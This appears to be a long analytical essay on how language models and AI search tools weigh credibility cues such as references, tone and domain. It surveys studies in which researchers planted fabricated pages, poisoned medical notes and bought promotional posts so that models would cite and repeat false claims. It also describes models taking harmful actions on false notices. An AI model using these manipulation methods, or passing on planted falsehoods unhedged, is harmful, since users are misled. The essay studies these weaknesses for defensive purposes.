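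This is good evidence that attention to a page's host can help. But the set of questions was small, and Yao and colleagues chose subjects on which obscure sites are prone to plausible mistakes. PageRank also measures prominence, and the researchers acknowledge that it can undervalue a respected specialist blog, or an official site that few pages link to. The addresses were also real ones that a search engine had returned, which makes them harder to fake than the typed labels in the experiment with invented registries.

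### A falsehood in a hospital's format

Language models can give a claim more weight because it looks official, even when it names no source. Omar and colleagues tested this with medical falsehoods in a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the researchers took real hospital discharge summaries and inserted one fabricated recommendation into each. They also used health myths from Reddit and 300 short clinical scenarios written by physicians. One note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary guidance.

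HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* gives the main figures. With neutral wording, the models accepted the false claim in 31.7% of 158,000 prompts. The rate was 46.1% for the hospital notes and 8.9% for the social media myths. It varied widely between models, from a low among OpenAI's GPT models to 63.6% for Gemma 3 4B. (Accounts of the study's size disagree: Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) counts 20 models, while Mount Sinai counts nine.)

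The gap between 46.1% for discharge notes and 8.9% for Reddit posts can't be attributed to format alone, because myths that circulate on Reddit have often drawn public rebuttals, which may have been in the models' training data. The fabricated recommendation was new, and it appeared in an otherwise genuine document. To isolate the effect of format, researchers would have to put the same falsehood into both a discharge note and a Reddit post.

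Rewording a claim gives a cleaner comparison, because the claim itself stays the same. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* restated each claim with ten kinds of bad argument, and eight of them lowered the acceptance rate or left it unchanged. An appeal to popularity, such as "everyone knows this", cut it from 31.7% to 11.9%, while an appeal to authority raised it. So these models reacted to some features of style, mostly by accepting claims less often when the argument was pushy. A manipulator can easily avoid this by leaving out the pushy argument and stating the falsehood flatly, as in the discharge notes.

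### Ratings and behaviour

A model's answers about which sources it finds credible are a poor guide to which sources it follows. Wan and colleagues had models rate paragraphs from 1 to 5 for how convincing they were, and the ratings had little relation to how often the models sided with each paragraph over a conflicting one. Schuster and colleagues compared stated and actual preferences in 195 combinations of model and source type. In 139, the stated preference went the same way as the behaviour but was stronger. In 38, it went significantly the other way. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favour outlets with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to high follower counts when choosing between stories.

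Models can take harmful actions based on claims they themselves rate as not very credible. For *Beyond Belief* (2026), Kanaan, Lee and colleagues wrote 196 false notices about matters such as payments, passwords and schedule changes. Five models rated each notice's credibility on a seven-point scale, then received a user's request to act on it with simulated tools. Gemini 3.6 Flash still took the harmful action for 27% of the notices it had rated 3 or lower, and Qwen3-14B did so for 99%. The user's direct request partly explains these rates. When the researchers removed it, the models took fewer harmful actions but also fewer legitimate ones.

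When the models did not give a rating first, they took harmful actions 15 percentage points more often on average, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's rate rose from 29% to 48%. So a study that collects ratings before it observes behaviour will make models look more careful than they normally are. Warning the models about misinformation helped four of the five. The warning reduced Gemini 3.6 Flash's rate of harmful actions on false notices to 7%, but it also reduced the share of genuine requests the model completed from 89% to 48%.

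### What editing documents misses

Edit experiments measure how much a cue changes a model's answer, but whether the answer should change depends on how well the cue separates reliable pages from unreliable ones. Wan's dataset doesn't record which side was right, so it can't show whether a model should have ignored the references. Tests of source names vary the name and hold the text fixed, so they don't show whether references or a neutral tone influence current models more than they influenced the models of 2023.

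Claude Instant also made each edit only once, while a real manipulator can keep trying. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), repeatedly refining fabricated evidence made false claims from real misinformation datasets steadily more convincing to models. After five rounds, the models' belief scores for the claims had risen by 87.3% on average. Fabricated evidence also changed 29% of GPT-5's suggestions on 800 requests for advice, such as whether to get vaccinated, often replacing cautious guidance with potentially harmful guidance.

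Most of these tests give the model a fixed set of documents, whereas live search tools choose their own and can look for more. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) tested six frontier models in an artificial internet where they could search as much as they liked. One plausible false article at the top of the results made their accuracy collapse. The models barely searched more, even though truthful articles were available throughout.

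## Does faking the cues work on AI search tools?

Companies now sell publishers advice on writing pages that AI search tools will retrieve, cite or repeat. This practice is usually called generative engine optimization, a name that comes from a paper Aggarwal and colleagues released in November 2023. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a critical survey of 45 studies, describes their test. For each of 10,000 queries, they gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results and had it write answers from them. They then rewrote one of the five pages, for instance by adding quotations, statistics or references, and measured what share of the answer the model attributed to that page, giving more weight to words near the start of the answer.

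An unedited page accounted for 19.3% of the answer on average. Adding references raised this to 24.6%, statistics to 25.2% and quotations to 27.2%. The 41% relative gain from quotations is the main source of the claim that such editing raises a page's visibility by "up to 40%".

This is compatible with Wan and colleagues' finding that references didn't raise a paragraph's win-rate. Aggarwal's team measured how many words a model drew from a page, not which side it took, and a model can quote at length from a page that argues for Yes and still answer No.

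Aggarwal's test also gave the model the rewritten page every time, so it couldn't show whether a search tool would have found the page. The set-up didn't strongly require the added statistics to be true, which makes the result relevant to faking. Because the five pages' shares add up to 100%, a gain for one page reduces the total left for the others. When the team added references, the fifth-place page's share rose by 115.1% and the first-place page's share fell by 30.3%.

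### Smaller gains in later tests

Puerto and colleagues tested methods of rewriting pages in *C-SEO Bench* (2025), using about 1,900 queries in six subject areas. By Martinez's count, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject significantly improved a page's position among the citations, and none of the three was in question answering. Some rewriting made the position worse. Moving a page higher in the list the model received had a larger effect than most rewriting, and the gains from rewriting shrank as more publishers adopted the same methods. The benchmark covers only honest methods, so it doesn't show what effect invented evidence has.

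Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, made up 80 brands and put six product pages for each on the open web. Each brand's pages had the same specifications, but one page had a plain description and the researchers rewrote each of the other five with a different method. They then gave the pages' addresses to ChatGPT (running GPT-6), Gemini and Grok and asked for a ranking.

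One method added statistics, and its instructions allowed hypothetical figures. A checking program flagged all 80 of the resulting descriptions for numbers that the specifications didn't support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". These pages came first for 10.0% of brands on ChatGPT, 11.3% on Grok and 5.0% on Gemini, compared with 16.7% expected from a random order. They still beat the plain pages, with an average position on ChatGPT of 3.18 against 5.28, where 1 is best. The product names, which included the name of the rewriting method, may have hurt them. In a comparison with neutral names, the pages with added statistics won for 21.3% of brands on ChatGPT instead of 12.5%.

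CORE, a program that keeps revising its text in response to models' rankings, did best. It came first for 76.3% of brands on ChatGPT, 67.5% on Grok and 66.3% on Gemini. The researchers had given it some of ChatGPT's rankings, which probably helped it there. Its lead also depended on the order of the addresses. In two fixed orders, its share of first places on Gemini was only 23.8% and 28.8%. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the same text directly, gave CORE the worst average position and most often put the plain page first, so a model doesn't have to reward this kind of writing.

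### A page must be found before it can be cited

Kong and colleagues supplied the addresses, so the tools didn't have to find the pages. In ordinary use they do. Martinez splits the chance that a tool cites a page into three parts:

$$P(\text{cited}) = P(\text{search}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{search}) \times P(\text{cited} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

An AI search tool sometimes answers from memory, so a page's chance of being cited depends on how often the tool searches, how often those searches retrieve the page, and how often the tool cites the page after retrieving it. As an invented example, suppose a tool runs a search for 80% of questions, retrieves a given page in 25% of those searches and cites it in 20% of the cases where it retrieves it. The chance of a citation is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.2, or 4%. If new wording raises the citation rate to 28% but makes the page match fewer searches,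 so that retrieval falls to 15%, the chance drops to about 3.4%.

Kim and colleagues found such a loss in SAGEO Arena, a 171,003-document test that Martinez also covers. Rewriting a page's body text reduced its presence in the top 20 search results by about 9% and its final citations by about 6%.

ChatGPT does not cite most of the pages it retrieves. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked it 80 questions, 20 times each. With GPT-5.5 Instant, it retrieved about 23 main pages per answer and cited between six and seven. Of the pages it found for a question, 44.5% turned up in only one of the 20 runs, so a publisher learns very little from asking a tool once and seeing a citation.

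Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, tested the features that consultants most often recommend, using 158,099 answers to commercial questions collected from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days. Across different websites, pages with an FAQ section received 18.1% more citations, pages with a summary box 20.9% more and pages with a named author 14.9% more. Among pages on the same website, none of these features made a significant difference. The tools cite some websites more often for other reasons, and those websites also use these features more.

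Within a website, pages were cited more if their titles and paragraphs matched the questions people ask. Wan and colleagues had found the same preference for relevance. Whether ChatGPT's search returned a page explained 32% of the variation in citations within a website, while the page's properties explained 2.8%. The study is observational and covers only commercial questions, but it gives little evidence that an author box or a summary increases citations by itself.

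The search step in AI tools also seems to favour established sources less than ordinary search does. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries through ordinary Google search, Google's AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries above its results) and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both AI products were significantly less likely than ordinary search to retrieve popular, government or educational sites, which leaves more room for obscure pages.

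### Fifteen features and ChatGPT's choices

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) at New York University Abu Dhabi studied which features of a page are associated with ChatGPT retrieving it and which with ChatGPT citing it. They took 282 questions from BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that come with lists of relevant pages, and used ChatGPT's logs to identify the pages it retrieved and the pages it cited. They compared 894 relevant pages that ChatGPT retrieved with 4,153 relevant pages it didn't, and 229 pages it cited with 9,358 it retrieved but didn't cite.

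The table gives odds ratios for ten of the 15 features. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds of retrieval (or citation) were twice as high for pages with the feature as for pages without it, holding the other 14 features constant. "Unclear" means the data are consistent with a ratio of 1, which would be no difference.

| Feature | Retrieval | Citation once retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate technical terms | 2.26 | 1.71 |
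| Statistics | 2.11 | 1.17 |
| Inline citations | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| Safety guidance | 1.25 | Unclear |
| Early summary | Unclear | 1.32 |
| Authoritative tone | Unclear | 0.75 |
| Named author, date and publisher | 0.88 | Unclear |
| Expert quotation | 0.87 | Unclear |
| Plain language | Unclear | 0.53 |
| Fluent prose | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The remaining five features were signs of spam or fraud, and none of them clearly helped. Keyword stuffing, for example, was associated with much lower odds of retrieval.

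Pages with evidence did better with ChatGPT and polished pages did worse, but some of this probably comes from the questions. BrowseComp includes questions such as how many yellow cards were shown in a particular football match, and a page that can answer that is bound to contain numbers. The analysis also doesn't control for how closely each page matches the question, so technical terms may partly stand in for relevance. Quotations and fluent writing went with lower odds of success here, although they helped in Aggarwal's test. That test measured the effect of editing pages, while this comparison only shows which features occur together with success.

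### Fifty-six planted pages

Guerra and colleagues then ran an experiment on the features that had looked helpful. They made up 56 harmless data voids, which are search topics with little or no reliable material. One was the claim that small aircraft are always red, which they tied to the 2026 Singapore Airshow. Another was a meaningless term, "algorithmic sanctuary zones". They published one page on each topic. Of these, 46 had all five features from the top of the table (technical terms, statistics, inline citations, safety guidance and an early summary), and the other ten had none of them.

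After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT (then running GPT-5.2), Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every topic in neutral, excited and sceptical tones, which gave 504 responses. The planted page appeared in 156 of them, or 31%. Of these, 144 used the page's content and linked to it, five repeated invented details without a link, and seven only listed the link. All the topics were fictional, so there was no real source for any of the claims.

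The five features had no measurable effect. The estimated odds of success with the features were about 0.82 times the odds without them, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.4. The gap looks smaller in the paper because it compares each group with the midpoint between the two. Guerra and colleagues conclude that they can rule out large effects.

Even that may be too confident, since only ten pages lacked the features. According to the same model, some topics were also much easier to exploit than others, for reasons it doesn't capture. In a rough calculation, this variation alone widens the interval to about 0.3 to 2.1. Adding references and statistics could therefore have doubled the odds of success or cut them by two thirds, and an experiment of this size might have missed either effect.

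Where the page was hosted mattered far more. The researchers put 20 pages on a domain more than six years old that search engines already indexed, 21 on new sites that they submitted to Google by hand, and 15 on new sites that they left for search engines to discover. The table shows the percentage of responses in which the planted page appeared.

| Host | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
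| Established domain | 38 | 78 | 52 |
| New site, submitted to Google | 43 | 14 | 30 |
| New site, not submitted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The odds of success on the established domain were 17.5 times the average for the three kinds of host (interval about 12 to 25). For new sites the team had submitted, the odds were 3.4 times the average (interval about 2.4 to 5). These intervals may be too narrow for the same reason as before, but the gap is large enough that it would remain if they were somewhat wider.

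The zeros in the bottom row more likely mean that the search step never found those pages than that the tools trust old domains. ChatGPT used pages on submitted new sites slightly more often than pages on the established domain, which doesn't fit a general preference for older domains. The experiment also used only one established domain, so it can't separate the effects of age, reputation and indexing. It shows most clearly that a page has to be findable, and that one findable page can be enough.

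The tools usually didn't warn the person asking. Of the 149 responses that used the planted content, 40 (26.8%) included a hedge such as "unverified" or "not yet confirmed". Sceptical questions got a warning in 18 of 44 responses, while neutral questions got the fewest, 8 of 50. Sceptical wording didn't reliably keep the planted page out of the answer.

### Invented topics on popular platforms

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University used sites that AI search tools already cite instead of setting up their own. They first collected 17,211 citations from ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok, Perplexity and six Chinese services. Depending on the tool, the 20 most-cited domains received between 20.5% and 70.8% of its citations. Many of these domains let ordinary people publish. The team tried to open accounts and post on 22 such platforms, and on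 15 of them the obstacles to doing both were low or moderate.

In the main replication, the researchers made up ten low-risk topics, including a snack shop, a television show and a community photography project. For each topic, they published one article on each of three platforms, including YouTube. They put distinctive invented details, called markers, in every article so that they could recognise its content in an answer. They then asked all ten tools three questions a day about each topic for a week. Of the 2,100 responses, 32.4% cited one of the articles and 28.8% contained a marker.

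Nine of the ten topics drew citations from at least three tools. The photography project did best, with citations from eight tools in 58.1% of responses. No tool cited the tenth topic, an aromatherapy storage box, apparently because the tools misread its name. DeepSeek was the only tool that cited none of the topics, but it spreads its citations over more domains than most other tools, so it may not have retrieved those three platforms. Neither case is evidence that a tool detected a fabrication.

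All the articles in the study's main experiments followed a similar template, with at least three signs of authority such as statistics, attributed quotations or links. There was no comparison group without them, so the study didn't test whether these cues helped. The choice of platform did affect the results. For five obscure travel destinations, the team put matched articles on a platform that the tools cite often and on one that they rarely or never cite. The article on the often-cited platform surfaced first every time. On the less-cited platforms, it took at least 20 posts to get any response, and 40 posts on a self-hosted site got no citation within a week.

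Opening an account on a well-known domain is much cheaper than making a domain well known, but a tool that judges sources only by domain treats the two alike. Firms already sell posts that exploit this. The researchers paid one firm $14 to promote an invented research topic, and it published 13 posts within half an hour. An hour later, ByteDance's Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its invented details. One purchase doesn't show how often such services succeed.

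Deleting a page doesn't immediately remove its influence. In another experiment, the team took down all its articles after 11 days, and Doubao was still citing them four days later.

### Cited, repeated, believed

An AI search tool can cite a page without adopting its claim. Liu and colleagues measured citation and adoption separately in an earlier experiment with three topics: an invented engineering concept, an invented keyboard, and a real question about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. They counted responses starting from the first day a tool cited one of their articles. For the invented concept, 62.9% of responses cited an article and 32.2% repeated a marker. For the keyboard, the figures were 36.4% and 4.7%. Perplexity cited the articles on the invented concept in 13 of 35 responses but repeated none of the markers.

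Counting the answers that repeat a marker doesn't show how many treat it as true, because the count includes answers that report the detail with doubt. Guerra and colleagues come closer by counting warnings, since an answer that repeats a fabricated claim without a hedge treats it as true. In their experiment, 109 of 504 responses (about 22%) did this. None of these studies examined whether readers believed the answers.

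The question about programmers was the hardest to influence. Three of ten tools cited the team's articles, and after that only 3 of 85 responses repeated a marker. People had already written a great deal about programmers, so the new articles competed with other sources. Liu and colleagues can't be sure that competition was the reason, because the three topics differed in other ways. If it was, the results for invented topics overstate what a company could do with a few articles about a well-covered subject such as aspartame. But a real campaign could publish far more, and Guerra and colleagues regard their single-page experiment as a lower bound.

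## Should a model ignore every cue that can be faked?

If models ignored references, neutral tone, named experts and every other cue that a dishonest publisher can easily copy, manipulators couldn't exploit those cues. The arguments for such a rule are good on subjects where many people are faking, but much weaker elsewhere. Another problem with the rule is that most of what models would fall back on is just as easy to fake.

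### What faking does to the numbers

In the earlier example, 60% of reliable pages and 20% of unreliable ones gave references, so references multiplied the odds that a page was reliable by 3. Now suppose that some unreliable publishers catch on. Write *p*<sub>r</sub> for the share of reliable pages with the cue and *p*<sub>u</sub> for the share of unreliable pages that would have it anyway. The faking rate, *f*, is the share of the other unreliable pages whose publishers add the cue to win belief. Those other pages make up 1 − *p*<sub>u</sub> of the unreliable total, so faking adds *f*(1 − *p*<sub>u</sub>) to the share that displays the cue, and the likelihood ratio becomes

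$$\frac{p_r}{p_u + f(1 - p_u)}$$

The last two columns of the table start from an even chance that a page is reliable.

| Faking rate | Unreliable pages with references | Likelihood ratio | Chance of reliability with references | Chance of reliability without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 3 | 75% | 33% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 1.5 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 0.75 | 43% | 67% |

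The cue gives no information when *f* equals (*p*<sub>r</sub> − *p*<sub>u</sub>)/(1 − *p*<sub>u</sub>), which is 0.5 here. Above that value, references are more common on bad pages than on good ones, so they count against a page.

The formula behind that last result assumes that reliable publishers don't react. If half of the reliable pages without references also add them, then at a faking rate of 0.5, 80% of reliable pages and 60% of unreliable ones have references, and the ratio is 1.33 instead of 1. When everybody adopts a cue, its ratio moves towards 1 but doesn't necessarily fall below it. A model that marked pages down for having references would also be very easy to fool, since deleting a bibliography takes even less effort than inventing one. So faking is a reason to reduce a cue's weight to zero, but hardly ever to make it negative.

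Something like this happened to the padlock that browsers used to show next to a web address. It meant only that the connection was encrypted, but people took it as a sign of an honest site. Phishing sites imitate real ones to steal passwords. Krebs on Security (2018) reported data from PhishLabs, a company that tracks them, showing that 49% had the padlock in the third quarter of 2018, up from 25% a year earlier. In the formula, that rise corresponds to a faking rate of 0.32 over one year. (Some of these sites may have got the padlock automatically from a hosting company, but the effect on the ratio is the same.) Most internet users still associated the padlock with legitimate sites. According to Bitdefender, Google's research in 2021 found that only 11% of Chrome users understood precisely what the icon meant, and Google decided to replace it with a neutral one.

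### When the cue is missing

A padlock is now almost no evidence that a site's owner is honest, but a missing padlock is still worth noticing. Chromium Blog's *Moving Towards a More Secure Web* (2016) announced that Chrome would start labeling pages as non-secure if they collected passwords or card numbers over an unencrypted connection. On such a connection, others on the network can read or alter the page before it arrives. A missing padlock therefore indicates a real defect, even if the site's owner is honest.

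Frequencies alone can produce the same asymmetry. Suppose 99% of reliable pages and 90% of unreliable ones have some cue. Seeing it raises an even chance of reliability only to 52%. Not seeing it lowers the chance to 9%, because 1% of reliable pages lack the cue and 10% of unreliable ones do, a likelihood ratio of 0.1. A missing cue is this informative only if almost every reliable page has it. References don't meet that condition, since 40% of the reliable pages in the example lack them. Dates on news stories and author names on medical papers are probably closer to the padlock in this respect.

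A careful manipulator will of course add the date. A model that looks for it will therefore catch only the careless ones, but that costs almost nothing, and it harms few honest publishers as long as nearly all of them have the cue. For this small group of cues, a blanket rule would discard useful evidence. (For any cue that is simply present or absent, the two cases stand or fall together at the limit. If its presence has a ratio of exactly 1, so does its absence.)

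### A dull question and a lucrative one

People fake cues more often when they stand to gain from it. Nobody makes much money from a wrong answer about how deep to plant tulip bulbs, but a seller can profit from a false claim that a supplement relieves joint pain. Suppose, then, that the faking rate for references is 0.02 on tulip pages and 0.6 on supplement pages. Using the same 60% and 20% as before, the likelihood ratio is 2.8 for tulips and 0.88 for the supplement. If a page starts with an even chance of being reliable, a reference list raises that chance to 74% for the tulip page and lowers it to 47% for the supplement page.

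Now suppose that a model has to choose between two contradictory pages, one reliable and one not. It picks the page with references if only one has them, and otherwise picks at random. It will be right 69% of the time about tulips and 46% of the time about the supplement. A model that ignores references will be right 50% of the time about both. On these invented figures, ignoring references lowers accuracy by 19 points on the tulip question and raises it by 4 points on the supplement question. A mistake about a supplement can do more harm than a mistake about tulips, so the comparison is slightly closer than these figures suggest.

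Some evidence from ordinary web search suggests that manipulators target profitable queries. *Cloaking* means showing a search engine one page and visitors another. *Improving Cloaking Detection Using Search Query Popularity and Monetizability* covered 10,000 queries and 3 million results, and found that the amount of cloaking depended on a query's popularity and how much advertising it attracted. Of the cloaked results for commercially valuable queries, more than 98.5% were spam, compared with 73.1% for popular queries. These percentages count only cloaked results, so they can't be used as faking rates.

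Two things weaken the argument. First, a chatbot supplies references and a neutral tone by default, so somebody who wants a quick page about tulips gets both without intending to deceive anyone. The ratio falls just as it would with deliberate faking. Second, dull questions aren't always safe, because a single planted page can do well if no honest page competes with it, as on the invented topics that Guerra and colleagues used.

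Still, the model doesn't need a precise estimate of the faking rate. In the example, going by references beats a coin toss whenever that rate is below 0.5. A model that can tell a question about tulips from one about supplements can usually tell whether the rate is below 0.5, which is enough to do better than a rule that treats all questions alike.

### Goodhart's law

The tulip calculation overstates the cue's value because it assumes the faking rate stays fixed whatever the model does. Goodhart's law, an idea from economics, is that a proxy measure stops being useful once it becomes a goal in itself. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, mention search rankings, credit scores and the visibility of academic papers as areas where people worry about this. If a widely used chatbot starts to favour pages with references, every publisher,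 including those who write about tulips, gains a reason to add them.

In their position paper *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026), Wen, Zhang and colleagues point out that honest optimizers, who add legitimate citations, and dishonest ones, who make up statistics and endorsements, both aim to appear in the answer. Wen and colleagues also expect firms that hide their commercial motives to do better than firms that advertise openly, which would push more and more firms to hide theirs.

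Keeping the rule secret won't solve this. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that people can work out a rule by watching its decisions, and that secrecy favours insiders. A more promising approach is to design the rule around how people will respond to it. *Strategic Classification* (2015) models this as a game in which one player sets a rule for classifying people, who then respond to it. In experiments on real data, classifiers built this way were more accurate than standard ones even when there was only a little gaming.

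Publishers write for human readers, Google and several companies' chatbots at once, so the amount of faking would hardly change if one of these audiences stopped looking at references. Publishers also respond to what they believe works, and consultants still recommend statistics and quotations although their effect on live AI search tools looks small or uncertain. In *Bad Beliefs*, Levy (2021) compares faking credibility to pollution, where each polluter gains, everybody shares the damage, and anyone who cleans up alone is worse off.

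Cues that can be faked may also keep some of their value. Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, discusses experiments in which chatbots changed people's political views mainly by giving them facts and evidence. Stafford thinks an arms race, in which each side finds, twists or invents facts, is already eroding the value of facts to some extent, but doubts that their value will fall to zero: "Some corruption isn't complete corruption." This argument is about persuading people, though, and a model that doesn't learn from its mistakes may be slower than they are to notice that it has been reading rubbish.

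Goodhart's law is still a good reason to discount a cue, as in Frankel and Kartik's model, especially for a company whose tool is popular enough to change what publishers do. But it would justify ignoring the cue entirely only if even a small reward attracted enough fakers to wipe out the benefit, and nobody has shown that.

### Gaming and improvement

Some publishers who want the reward will earn it by improving what they publish. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, formally distinguish improvement from gaming. A response to a rule is improvement if it raises the quality that the rule is meant to detect, and gaming if it raises only the score. In their example, a company favours programmers who contribute to open-source projects. The rule produces better programmers if contributing improves their skills, but if good programmers merely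 happen to contribute more, applicants who add contributions raise only their scores.

A real reference that supports a sentence makes a page better because readers can check the claim, even if the publisher added it only to raise the page's score with a chatbot. An invented reference raises the score without helping readers check anything.

Miller and colleagues also show that a rule can improve quality even when it rewards only a symptom of quality. In their example, quality produces the cue, and the rule looks only at the cue. Average quality changes by −*C*<sub>12</sub>, where *C*<sub>12</sub> is a number that captures how working on quality affects the effort needed to get the cue. If *C*<sub>12</sub> is −0.5, working on both together takes less effort than working on the cue alone, and quality rises by 0.5. If it is 0, people work only on the cue and quality stays the same. If it is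 0.5, quality falls by 0.5, because working on the cue takes effort away from quality.

Before chatbots, reading widely on a subject was probably the easiest way to produce twenty relevant references, which would make *C*<sub>12</sub> negative. Now that chatbots can produce them, reading is no longer the easiest way unless somebody checks the references.

Kleinberg and Raghavan reach a similar point with a classroom example. A student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework, and the teacher sees only the two marks. Suppose that an hour of study contributes 2 units to each mark, while an hour of cheating contributes 3 units to the test and an hour of copying 3 units to the homework. Dishonesty is the quicker way to raise either mark. But to match one hour of study, the student needs 40 minutes of cheating and another 40 of copying, which is 80 minutes in all. A teacher who balances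 the two marks properly can therefore get the student to do nothing but study. The condition is

$$\frac{\alpha_{2T}}{\alpha_{1T}} + \frac{\alpha_{2W}}{\alpha_{3W}} \geq 1$$

where α<sub>2T</sub> and α<sub>2W</sub> are what an hour of study contributes to the test and the homework, α<sub>1T</sub> is what an hour of cheating contributes to the test, and α<sub>3W</sub> is what an hour of copying contributes to the homework. Here the sum is 2/3 + 2/3, or 1.33. If cheating and copying each contributed 5 units an hour, the sum would be 0.8. The student could then match an hour of study with 48 minutes of dishonesty, and no grading scheme that rewards higher marks could make studying the best use of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if any such scheme can work, a simple weighted sum of the marks can, so a cleverer formula won't help.

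On the web, research improves both a page's references and its statistics, while faking them used to take two separate efforts. Suppose that an hour with a chatbot can produce fifty times as many plausible references as an hour of research, or fifty times as many plausible statistics. If a language model scores pages by a weighted sum of the two, an hour of research adds at most 4% as much to the score as an hour spent faking whichever cue has more weight. The gap is actually larger, because the chatbot can fake both at once. As long as nobody opens the references, no choice of weights will make research the quicker way to look reliable. Publishers also don't know exactly what the models reward, and *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to people who only partly understand the scoring rule or the causal relationships involved.

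Rewarding references won't turn bad publishers into good ones if nobody checks the references. It works better with publishers who have already done the research, because they can add their sources in a few minutes and give readers something to check. Kleinberg and Raghavan object to rules whose outcomes people can't influence, because such rules remove the incentive to improve along with the incentive to cheat. Ignoring references altogether would be such a rule.

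### Honest authors and the choice between experts

Many honest people write badly, or write well without footnotes. A nurse who describes a common mistake with inhalers on a personal site may be right and cite no references. If the model chooses between two contradictory pages as before, and nobody fakes references, the unreliable page will be the only one with references in 8 disputes out of 100. At a faking rate of 0.5, that rises to 24, because fakers add references to their pages while pages like the nurse's still have none.

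With no faking, though, the reliable page is the only one with references in 48 disputes out of 100, so going by references helps honest authors far more often than it hurts them. At a faking rate of 0.5, it helps and hurts them equally often, and this objection becomes the same as the one about erosion, except that it also raises a problem of fairness. The same people lose every time, which an average accuracy figure doesn't show.

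A layperson who hears two experts contradict each other faces a similar problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five things the layperson can go by: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with each, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), signs of bias and the experts' past records. Only specialists can assess some of the statements in those arguments, but a layperson may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does, which Goldman counts as some evidence of greater knowledge. Goldman warns that speed and smoothness are poor signs of knowledge, because coached witnesses and skilled debaters have them too. Goldman also cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's point that an expert's manner is least trustworthy where people pay high prices for a convincing one.

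Goldman is more confident about bias. In one review of studies on new cancer drugs, 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. However, a page can hide who paid for it.

Levy thinks Goldman's tests are the right ones but laypeople can't use them, because people fake the signs and everyone knows it. *Bad Beliefs* gives examples. Climate sceptics set up a "Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change", whose reports had the same format and sections as the real international panel's. A small group of conservative doctors founded the American College of Pediatricians, and many people mistook its statement against gender reassignment surgery for the view of the profession. Drug companies worked with the publisher Elsevier on promotional material that looked like peer-reviewed journals. When this came out,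 it made the real journals look worse, so faking also makes people trust honest sources less than they should.

In a later paper, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) argues that people can use such tests only to extend trust they already have. They move from the institutions they trust to the experts those institutions endorse, so people who trust the wrong institutions end up trusting the wrong experts. Levy also expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are good debaters too. In *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, Simpson and Handfield (2025) share the aim of cleaning up the information people receive, but maintain that it is irrational to defer to authority uncritically.

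Unlike Goldman's layperson, a language model often knows enough medicine or history to judge the argument itself. When it knows too little and has to search, Levy's point about extending trust applies fairly well. A reference to a journal the model has good grounds to trust can justify some trust in the text that cites it, if the journal really did publish the article. A neutral tone doesn't justify trust in this way, because it isn't connected to anything the model already trusts.

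People are not much of a standard for models to copy, because they often judge a site by its looks. Wan and colleagues raised the idea of bringing models closer to human judgement, but they write that the solution is "not clear cut". People disagree about which websites are credible, and users may not want a model to choose for them. Wan and colleagues also mention other options, including telling models which sources are trustworthy, limiting searches to a trusted set, summarizing both sides and asking the user.

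### What the user sees

A faked cue can mislead the model and then the person who reads its answer. If a page cites an invented study and the model repeats "according to a study", the user sees a claim that the model appears to endorse. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that the same assistant may produce a claim, name an authority for it and describe the evidence. A claim can have a citation without evidence that supports it, and a user who reads only the answer sees just the citation.

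In the experiment in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people rated answers with one citation as more trustworthy than answers with none, but five citations did no better than one. This suggests that they respond more to the presence of a source than to the amount of support. They did notice quality to some extent, since they rated answers with random citations as significantly less trustworthy than answers with valid ones. But random citations are fairly easy to spot, and a manipulator would choose ones that look relevant.

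A rule to ignore every cue that can be faked wouldn't remove the danger of false assurance. A model that ignored references when choosing between pages would still have to cite the page it chose, and its user would still see a source. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) reports that AI tools are inventing and garbling fewer references in their own answers, but an accurate citation of a bad page doesn't make the page better. The worry about false assurance does support a rule about wording. A model that hasn't checked a study should report that the page cites it, without implying that it has read the study.

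### What the model would have left

A model that ignored references, tone, named experts and statistics would still need a way to choose between pages, and the most obvious remaining guide is how closely a page matches the question. A manipulator can easily fake a close match, and can also fake agreement by publishing a claim twice. Such repetition swayed every model that Schuster and colleagues tested.

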